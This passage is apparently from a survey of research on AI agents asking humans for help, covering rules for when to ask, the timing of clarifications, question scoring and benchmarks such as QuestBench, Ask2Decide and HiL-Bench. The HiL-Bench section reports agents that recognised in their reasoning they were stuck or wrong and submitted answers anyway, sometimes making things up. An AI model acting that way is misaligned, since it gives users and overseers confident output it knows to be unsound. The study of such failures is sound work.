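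An agent in this position has no obvious way to choose a threshold for asking. Danesh and colleagues chose one by simulation. They trained a weaker version of the agent on fewer tasks, had the fully trained agent act as the expert, and picked the threshold that scored best for this pair. The score subtracted a penalty for each step the expert took, and they averaged it over a range of penalties.

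None of the 23 methods compared came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal came first in 14, but one of the strongest called the expert at random, with a probability chosen in rehearsal. Methods based on the agent's confidence in its next action usually beat a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar situations.

Danesh and colleagues then tested what was limiting performance. Replacing the rehearsal with a perfect measure of test performance made little difference in most environments, but replacing the rules with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the real test tasks with the real expert produced large gains in 10 of the 19. Most of the rules compare a single number with a threshold, which seems too simple.

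The trained policies also did better in 15 environments when they received the agent's raw observations, not just its internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to act alone may not represent its weaknesses in a form that an asking policy can use. This matters for Nguyen and colleagues' design, in which the asking policy receives the acting policy's features and move probabilities but not the descriptions.

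The rehearsal needs some knowledge of how badly the agent will do on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a suitable weaker agent, so the rehearsal might work less well in environments they did not test.

### Learning from past help

An agent can learn a benefit rule from records of past help. Jiang and colleagues used this approach to train an exploring robot to alert a remote operator. For every moment in the training records, they calculated how much new ground the robot covered on its own and how much it covered after the operator stepped in. A network learned to predict both amounts from the robot's recent speed, movement and progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. The robot then used its estimates of long-run reward to decide whether to send an alert.

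One of the alternatives they tested used only the two predictions, alerting the operator when the robot was likely to make little progress alone and more than a little with help. Both thresholds were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The areas explored in simulation show how much this contributed:

| Rule for sending alerts | Expert operators | Novice operators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: robot slow or covering no new ground | 199 m² | 190 m² |
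| Thresholds on the two predictions | 219 m² | 205 m² |
| Full policy with long-run rewards | 232 m² | 217 m² |

Almost three fifths of the improvement over the fixed rule comes from predicting the benefit of help, and the rest comes from considering later consequences.

In real-robot sessions without alerts, where participants decided for themselves when to step in, the robot explored 569 square meters on average. Alerts from the fixed rule increased this by 27 square meters, while the learned policy increased it by 109 with fewer alerts. Of the learned policy's alerts, 63% led to an intervention and then to progress, compared with 47% for the fixed rule. The learned policy sent most of its alerts when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone, and among those moments it favored the ones where it predicted that help would work.

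### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that is going to ask also has to know how long it can wait. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by fixing when the agent received a missing fact. In each of 84 tasks, a message supplied the fact at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the length of a normal run. For comparison, the agents also did each task with complete instructions and with the fact missing throughout. Four models made three attempts per condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

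The paper starts from a simple bound. If V(0) is the value of having the fact at the start, its value at time t is at most

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If the fact would have raised the success rate by 0.4 and half the work depends on it, a late answer can add at most 0.2. The paper argues that C rises quickly for a missing goal, which affects everything the agent does, and more slowly for a missing input, such as the location of a file, which affects only some steps.

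The paper doesn't measure C, and its definition is too strict as written. If every action depends on the goal, C is 1 from the first action and an answer never has any value, which contradicts the results. The bound makes more sense if C is the share of the whole task that the agent can no longer redo.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require software tools, SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real code, and TheAgentCompany has office work in a simulated firm.

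| Benchmark and missing fact | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
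| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The timing of clarification mattered most clearly for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. One task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". The user wanted CSV, but without further guidance the models produced JSON. When they learned this 10% of the way through the task, they produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard several actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Supplying a missing input on MCP-Atlas stayed slightly useful until about the midpoint, perhaps because agents could find some of the information by exploring.

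The paper's results contradict the claim in its abstract that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents scored 0.68 when they received a missing constraint 90% of the way through the task and 0.56 when they never received it. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped. On MCP-Atlas, a late goal made almost no difference, and a late input lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of only about two cases in 28, where a case is one model attempting one task.

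Other differences are just as fragile. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 for missing goals amounts to five cases out of 18. MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks take a single action, so all five injection points coincide, which may partly explain the flatter results there. After correction for multiple comparisons, the benefit was significant only for missing goals and constraints that were critical to the result, and only up to the 30% injection point.

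Waiting also wastes work. On TheAgentCompany, when the message came 10% of the way through a run, all the actions before it also appeared in a run with complete instructions. When it came 90% of the way through, 22% of the earlier actions did not. This figure overstates the waste, since the agent learned something from some of those actions.

In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, three models could ask questions at any time and were told that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task had something missing, so asking in half of them is not obviously too much. It also evaluates the models' timing against results pooled from all three benchmarks, although on TheAgentCompany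 it hardly mattered when the agent learned the goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of its sessions compared with 11%.

Newer models also ask rarely in some settings. In *PersonaCUABench* tasks where the agent had to find information and the user had left out a requirement, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. These rates do not measure whether the models that stayed silent had noticed the missing requirement.

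### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that can recover from its mistakes can learn from some of them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask for help when it can't recover. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus its own.

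The paper's first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls toward zero as the number of rounds T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some settings, an agent that gradually stops asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the situations into many sections and makes the safe action in each section independent of the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent has asked in only a few sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong in about 500,000 rounds. If wrong actions carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million.

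The second theorem gives conditions under which the agent can ask less and less while its regret also goes to zero:

- Similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between x and x′.
- The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set is simple enough to learn. Either it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which makes it learnable even if an opponent picks the situations, or it has a finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, and the situations are sufficiently random.

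The dangerous setting in the first theorem satisfies the similarity condition too. What it lacks is a simple set of policies.

The algorithm mostly follows whichever policies have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. This second test resembles an uncertainty rule, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than the agent's confidence, so it can make the agent ask even when it is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

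Over T rounds, the number of requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with n = 1 asks about 100,000 times in a million rounds, and one with n = 10 asks about 720,000 times. For any realistic description of a house, the theorem therefore allows the agent to ask almost constantly for a very long time.

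This first model covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions permanently rule out others. Under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero. Both results are relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy them and still be unsafe.

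## Deciding what to ask

An agent that has decided to ask needs some way to represent what it is missing. It can pick from a short menu of request types, name an empty slot in a known structure, or write a question in ordinary language. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the old rice cooker or the new one:

| Form | Request | What the agent has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | GOAL ("describe the goal more fully") | Which request type helps in which situation |
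| Slots | Ask for "model" in the command fetch(item: rice cooker, model: ?, room: kitchen) | Which missing value matters most |
| Free-form | "Do you want the old cooker with the dented lid, or the one you bought on Saturday?" | What it is missing, and how to say so |

A fixed menu of requests suits learning by trial and error because the agent makes the same few requests thousands of times. Each time Nguyen and colleagues' robot used one of its three request types, it learned something about when that type helps. But the robot can't use the GOAL request to mention that there are two cookers, so the owner may reply that the cooker is white and stands by the sink, which could be true of both.

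A free-form question can request exactly the information the agent lacks, but the agent may never ask the same question twice, so it gets little experience with any one question. The number of possible word sequences is also vast. A language model rarely writes nonsense, which greatly narrows the choice, but many sensible questions remain, and success at the end of a task doesn't reveal which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng simplify the decision about when to ask. Their model chooses to think, ask or answer, and writes a question in its own words only if it chooses to ask.

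Slots are a compromise for tasks that already have a structure, such as a flight booking that needs a date and a destination. A tool with six empty parameters allows only 63 questions, including those that ask about several parameters at once, so an agent can score them all. The agent can also reuse what it learns about asking which room an object is in when it has to fetch something else. But some missing information has no slot. If rice is cooking in the new cooker, nothing in the fetch command prompts the robot to ask whether it may unplug the cooker.

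### Scoring questions about slots

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, built a slot method called SAGE-Agent for language models that use software tools. It works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes commands that might carry out the user's request, leaving unknown values blank.
2. Each parameter gets a certainty of 1 if its value is known, 1/n if it has n possible values, and 0.0001 if the possibilities are endless. Multiplying these gives the certainty of a whole command.
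3. The language model writes several questions and lists the parameters that each would settle.
4. The agent scores the questions, asks the best one, uses the reply to rule out values, and starts again.

To score a question, the method sorts the commands into groups, one for each possible answer:

score = Σ (highest certainty in each group) − highest certainty overall − λ × (number of times the agent has already asked about these parameters).

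Suppose there are two cookers and two rooms, and the robot knows neither which cooker the owner wants nor which room it is in. The four possible commands each have a certainty of 0.25. Asking about the cooker creates two groups, so the score is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. This is because the answer raises the chance of a fully correct command from 0.25 to 0.5. Once the robot has the answer, asking about the room scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The robot stops asking when the best score falls below a tenth of the highest certainty, when it is certain enough, or when it runs out of questions.

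Apart from the last term, this is the value of a question for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for a fully correct command and 0 otherwise. This scoring makes the method easy to apply, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad, so fetching the wrong cooker counts the same as putting the right one on the wrong shelf. The method also treats all possible values of a parameter as equally likely, even if the cooker is in the kitchen 70% of the time.

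The penalty for repetition can also make a robot guess when it should ask again. Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5. If the robot asks about the room and the owner says "downstairs, I think" when both possible rooms are downstairs, asking again scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the robot guesses. In their tests, though, the penalty reduced the number of questions by 18% to 27%, while the measures of success changed by less than 3%.

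They tested the method on ClarifyBench, a set of 716 tasks such as editing documents and booking travel, with a simulated user. These are the results for ambiguous requests when the agents ran on GPT-4o:

| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting (ReAct) | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Information gain (Active Task Disambiguation) | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Prompt to anticipate ambiguities (ProCoT) | 54.3% | 2.07 |
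| ReAct with details of the tools' parameters | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from adding the parameter details to the standard prompt. This raised the share of correct calls by almost 13 percentage points, and SAGE-Agent added only 4 more. Results varied so much between tasks that the 4-point difference could be chance. Scoring had a clearer effect on the number of questions, which it cut by almost half. Even so, SAGE-Agent asked an average of 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete.

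The test also favors slot methods, because Suri and colleagues created many of the ambiguous requests by hiding up to three values from a successful tool call. Each missing piece of information in those requests therefore corresponds to a slot.

### Four tests of a good question

A good question passes four tests, and each of these examples fails one of them:

1. *It targets a real gap.* The owner has said that the cooker is in the room where the robot charges, and the robot asks which room the cooker is in. It could have worked this out.
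2. *The answer could change what the agent does.* In one task from *From Questions to Decisions*, an agent plans a candy recipe without today's price for glucose syrup. The true price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so there is no point in asking.
3. *The helper can answer it.* The robot asks how much the cooker weighs, so that it can adjust its grip. The owner has never weighed it.
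4. *The agent can use the answer.* The robot asks which cupboard to open, and the owner says, "The one my grandmother painted." The robot can't tell who painted a cupboard.

A question that fails any of these tests also has no value under the formula for the value of a question. The tests are still useful because each failure needs a different remedy. A robot that asks for information it could work out needs better reasoning, while one that can't find the painted cupboard needs to know the house better or to ask where the cupboard is.

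The second test needs care when a decision requires evidence. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) keeps a question if its answer is needed to support a decision, even if the preferred decision would stay the same. A food bank may intend to deliver to a household whatever the answer, but still have to confirm that the household is eligible. The paper also notes that more facts may not help when a constraint blocks the plan. If the owner wants the cooker by six and the pantry is locked until seven, the robot should ask whether seven would do.

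### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can choose the right question to ask when a problem is incomplete. Each problem lacks one fact needed to solve it, so the right question is beyond dispute, and the model picks its question from a list. For example, given "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?", the model should ask how many eggs she had at first, not how many she ate.

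The logic problems give rules and facts about an imaginary person, and the planning problems involve stacking blocks whose starting positions are partly unknown. The models received no worked examples:

| Model or method | Logic | Planning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |
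| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |
| Search program, up to 10 steps | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% |

The mathematics problems average 3.5 variables, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. An ordinary search program solves nearly all of them, so the models' difficulty is keeping track of many possible chains of reasoning.

Li, Kim and Wang also tested whether the models failed because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. They supplied the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On planning, Gemini's accuracy at choosing the question rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, so it often missed the right question even when it could have solved the problem with the answer. On logic, accuracy barely changed, but this is weak evidence because the filter removed almost no problems. The solutions there are either true or false, and a model needed to get only one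 version of each problem right for the problem to be kept.

Models' ability to detect that a problem was missing information correlated only weakly with their ability to identify what was missing. The correlation was 0.09 on logic and 0.11 on planning, and higher on mathematics, at 0.26 for the word problems. A model that is good at detecting incomplete problems may therefore still need training in what to ask.

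Zhao and colleagues later made the task harder by turning *QuestBench* mathematics problems into conversations in which the model has to notice that information is missing and write its own question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 35.4% of the problems correctly and GPT-4.1 32.0%, and each obtained the missing information in only about a third of the conversations in which it gave an answer. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to ask questions answered 53.9% correctly and obtained the information 83.5% of the time. The earlier models had picked the right question from a list about nine times out of ten, so recognizing a good question seems much easier than asking one unprompted, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Neither test covered the models of late 2026.

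*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) extends the logic problems to cases with several missing facts and several turns. In these problems, a set of facts is sufficient if knowing their values determines the solution, whatever those values are. *QuestBench*'s method for finding one missing fact doesn't find the smallest sufficient set when several are missing, so the paper builds larger sets one fact at a time.

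### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* measures how often models ask about missing facts that make no difference to the result, which the accuracy scores in *QuestBench* don't show. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing, with 235 hidden facts in total. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The helper knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which does not. The paper calls the second fact a twin of the first, because the two sound equally important.

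To measure how much a fact matters, a solver compares the problem with and without it:

regret = minimum over all plans of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact).

The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If one plan is best in both versions, the regret is 0 and the agent can safely ignore the fact. Unlike the value of a question, regret is calculated from the worse case instead of the average, so the solver can compute it without an estimate of how likely the fact is.

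A fact's importance can depend heavily on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 if it also knows all the other hidden facts. The same task has an unwritten rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. That rule has a regret of 0 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.141 if it also knows all the other hidden facts. An agent that considers one question at a time could therefore dismiss the ride limit too early.

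The agents could ask questions and run a solver before submitting a first plan. The table shows the share of each kind of fact that they learned before doing so:

| Model | Facts that change the plan | Twins | Same, 17 large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% and 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% and 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% and 27% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | |

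GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three asked slightly more often about facts that mattered than about facts that didn't, but this difference disappeared on the large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task. When facts were missing, 58% of GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were impossible to carry out, and its first plans had an average loss of 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start.

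But learning about a twin is not always a mistake. The agent doesn't know that vehicle 2 is due back at 10:40 until it asks. If the answer could have been 9:00, the question may have been worth asking even though the true answer changes nothing. Even a perfect questioner would uncover some twins, so the small gap between the two columns probably makes the models' choices look worse than they were. The poor first plans are stronger evidence that the agents missed important facts.

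An agent with a solver could do better by trying different answers before it asks. If the best plan is the same for every plausible return time of vehicle 2, the agent can skip asking when that vehicle will return. The paper suggests a similar method, in which the solver ranks questions by regret, but does not test it.

Asking more can still help overall. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked more often than any other model and its results improved most. But on two of the three benchmarks, it gained the least per question. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on simulated office work, where it asked in only 18% of runs. Models that ask only in obvious cases tend to score higher on this measure, so Gemini's questions may not have been better written.

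### How people answer

How useful a question is also depends on how people reply, and simulated helpers can be too generous. In *From Questions to Decisions*, 19 people played the helper to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They were given the hidden facts and a check of each plan the agent proposed, and could use a tool that identified which fact a question was about, but they answered in their own words. The researchers also gave a language model a simple prompt to play the helper on the same tasks.

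People and the simulated helper differed most in how they replied to a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for the simulated helper. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters compared with 35. An agent that practices with the simulated helper can submit a poor plan and wait for the correction, but when a person writes only "no, that won't work", the agent has to ask what is wrong.

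The researchers then used these sessions to build a more realistic helper, which replies in three steps. A program first picks a reaction, such as rejecting the plan or giving a hint, with probabilities taken from nine of the participants. A language model then selects the facts the agent asked about. A second call to the model writes a reply of typical human length, using real replies as style examples. This helper withheld the correcting fact in 48% of cases, and 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

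The more realistic replies made less difference to the final plans than one might expect. After up to two revisions, the average loss was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with the calibrated helper and 0.085 with the simple one, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. One reason may be that even a bare rejection can prompt the agent to recheck its plan. The participants were not real dispatchers or nurses, who might explain more or might not know which fact the plan had violated.

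### Several questions in one message

An agent can ask for several facts at once, and some scoring rules reward this. In the example with two cookers and two rooms, SAGE-Agent's formula gives 0.75 to a question about both the cooker and the room, and 0.25 to a question about only one of them. Adding a parameter to a question never lowers its score if the agent has not already asked about that parameter, because the formula does not penalize length. Zhao and colleagues also gave their model a slightly higher reward when one message covered every missing detail.

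Asking for two facts together also helps when neither is worth asking for alone, as with the floor and the room in the four-room search. An agent that looks only one message ahead can still find that the pair is worth asking for if it considers requesting both in the same message.

The drawback of asking questions together is that one answer may make another question unnecessary. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want her old cooker or her new one, and the robot knows only where the old one is. If it asks at once which cooker she wants and where the new one is, she always has two questions to answer. If it asks which cooker first, it needs to ask the second question only when she wants the new one. She then answers 1.5 questions on average, but half the time the robot interrupts her twice.

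Long lists of questions can also get incomplete replies. People in the Ask2Decide sessions revealed about 1.4 facts per reply, and the simulated helper sends back any question that covers more than three objects. Agents also find it hard to write a complete list. Zhao and colleagues' trained model obtained every missing detail in 67.9% of conversations when it could send two messages before answering, but in 50.1% when it could send only one. With two messages, a prompt called FATA, which makes a model list its questions before answering, achieved 50.3%, compared with 21.4% for the original 7-billion-parameter model.

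### Open questions and options

"The old cooker or the new one?" is easy to answer, and the robot can match the reply to a command. But the owner may want a cooker that isn't listed, such as one she lent to a neighbor. "Which cooker do you want?" lets her say so, though the robot may find her reply harder to interpret. KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, reduces the risk of leaving out the right answer by including an option for anything not on its list. A yes-or-no question about a single possibility is riskier still, since "no" may leave many others open.

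Options help only if the agent has already thought of the right kind of gap. About a quarter of the hidden facts in Ask2Decide are rules that the records don't contain, such as the limit on ride length. An agent has to suspect that there is a limit before it can ask how long a ride may last, but it can ask "Are there any other constraints?" without suspecting any particular rule.

That question doesn't work in Ask2Decide, because the helpers answer only questions about specific objects. Otherwise, an agent could get every hidden fact at once. This restriction makes the benchmark a better test of targeted questions, but a sensible agent would try the general question too. A real dispatcher might well reply that vehicle 1 has to be back at ten, or might say "no, that's everything" because the ride limit is too familiar to mention.

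## Noticing that help is needed and acting on it

To know when to ask for help, an agent has to notice that information is missing, judge whether it can find that information alone, and ask if it can't. Suppose a robot is sent to fetch a rice cooker and finds two on the kitchen shelf. It first has to notice that its instructions fit both. It then has to judge whether it can work out which one its owner meant, perhaps because she said she bought it on Saturday and one box has a dated receipt. If it can't, it has to ask her. A robot that fails at any of these steps brings back a cooker without asking, so its behavior alone doesn't show which ability it lacks.

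The remedies differ, though. A robot that never noticed the second cooker has to learn to compare its instructions with what it finds. A robot that searched the kitchen for an hour needs to judge better what it can learn by searching. A robot that concluded only the owner knows, but then guessed, may just need an easier way to reach her. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* puts detection first in any setting, because a model that can't tell what is missing won't ask for it, look it up or run a test to find it.

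### How an experiment can separate them

Evaluations need to measure whether an agent asks at the right times as well as how often it asks. *CLEAT* (2026) compares several methods on IN3, a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Methods that asked about similar shares of the vague instructions differed substantially in how often they correctly judged whether a question was needed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this judgment with pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always asks gets half of the tasks wrong. In some pairs the detail is visible from the start, and in others it appears only once the agent uses its tools, so the pairs test careful reading of the instructions separately from noticing a problem during the work.

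An experimenter can also change one thing at a time and see whether the agent does better:

| Change | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| Supply the missing fact | The agent can do the task, so the gap was the obstacle |
| Tell the agent that something is missing | It had not detected the gap |
| Tell it that searching won't find the answer | It had misjudged what it could settle alone |
| Give it a clear way to ask, and permission | It had not made a request it had reason to make |

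The changes overlap in practice, since telling the robot that something is missing also hints that it may ask.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They used the agents' written reasoning to check whether the agents recognized that a question was incomplete, and separately examined what the agents did next. The agents often failed to notice that details were missing, and when they noticed, they often went ahead without asking. Their reports met the user's needs less well, but the cited sources supported the claims about as often as with the complete questions, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

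An agent's judgment about whether it can close a gap alone is harder to observe. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* measures something close to it. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did, but their ability to distinguish the tasks they will solve from those they won't has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. An agent that gives itself a 70% chance on every task and solves 70% of them is well calibrated, but it can't use that confidence to decide which tasks to ask about.

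### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues created the most detailed test of these abilities, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, for the company Scale AI in April 2026. It has 300 tasks. Half are repairs to real software, and half are database questions that the agent answers by writing a query. Annotators took tasks that leading models could usually solve and added three to five blockers to each, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a gap that prevents a correct result and that the agent can't fill by searching on its own.

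About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as a question about the number of "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. Human reviewers checked that each blocker was realistic, had one exact resolution, and could not be guessed. They rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could resolve with a common default, such as retrying three times. Automatic checks then confirmed that models solved each task no more than 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model solved it about 90% of the time with all the answers supplied.

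Most blockers become apparent only as the agent works. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask for help, but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore them.

The agent asks through a tool called ask_human. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question", even if the question is on the right topic but too broad. If a message covers two blockers, the model answers only one. The model is strict and accepts only 91% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant.

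### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with two fractions. Precision P is the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall R is the share of blockers it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Then R is 0.8, P is 0.08, and Ask-F1 is 0.128 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The ordinary average of R and P would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two fractions, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

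The formula can also give a higher score to an agent that fails than to one that could succeed. On the same task, an agent that asks one relevant question and guesses the answers to the other four blockers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, for a score of 33%. An agent that resolves all five blockers with 50 questions scores 18%, although only this agent can complete the task. Unlike the value of a question, Ask-F1 does not account for whether the answers achieve enough to justify the time spent giving them.

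### Results from spring 2026

In the following table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Questions relevant | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
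| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The models could do most of these tasks when they had the facts, so the large drops come from missing information. On coding, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far fewer tasks, which fits the objection to the formula. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models found fewer blockers in code because they know many common programming patterns, one of which always seems to fit. They can more easily recognize that they don't know a database's private definition of "overcrowded".

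In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by what went wrong. The GPT models mostly failed to notice that information was missing. They formed a wrong belief early and built on it, and their failures looked much the same whether or not they could ask. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini 3.1 Pro often noticed that something was missing in the database tasks, but its questions were too vague to get the right information. It asked 6.6 questions per database task, compared with 1.7 for GPT-5.4.

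Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This is the clearest sign that detecting a gap and acting on it are separate abilities, but the evidence is limited. The researchers report this behavior in 9 of the 20 runs (45%) in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and in those runs it had no tool for asking. When it had the tool, the figure was 8 of 20 (40%), compared with 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31% for Gemini. These figures include any run in which the agent submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. Only Claude wrote that a task was infeasible.

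### Scores since the spring

Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* is a public leaderboard whose main score appears to be the same success rate over three attempts, for both kinds of task combined. These were some of the scores on December 5, 2026, each with a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
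| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The leaderboard scores can't be compared directly with those in the April paper, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a combined score of 24%. Within the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, and it is close to the 80% that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in April when given all the information. The top models may therefore have closed most of the gap that HiL-Bench showed in the spring, but measuring what remains would require their scores with full information.

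The top three scores are too close to rank with confidence. The highest is from a model that Meta released on October 12, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Meta holds a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, Fortune (2026) reported. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers can train on them or on similar ones, and Trinh and colleagues had already shown that such training works.

Scale Labs also tells each agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve, so the scores measure how well models ask when invited to. A model that scores well may still fail to ask elsewhere, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 usually did in *PersonaCUABench* when an information-finding task left out a requirement.

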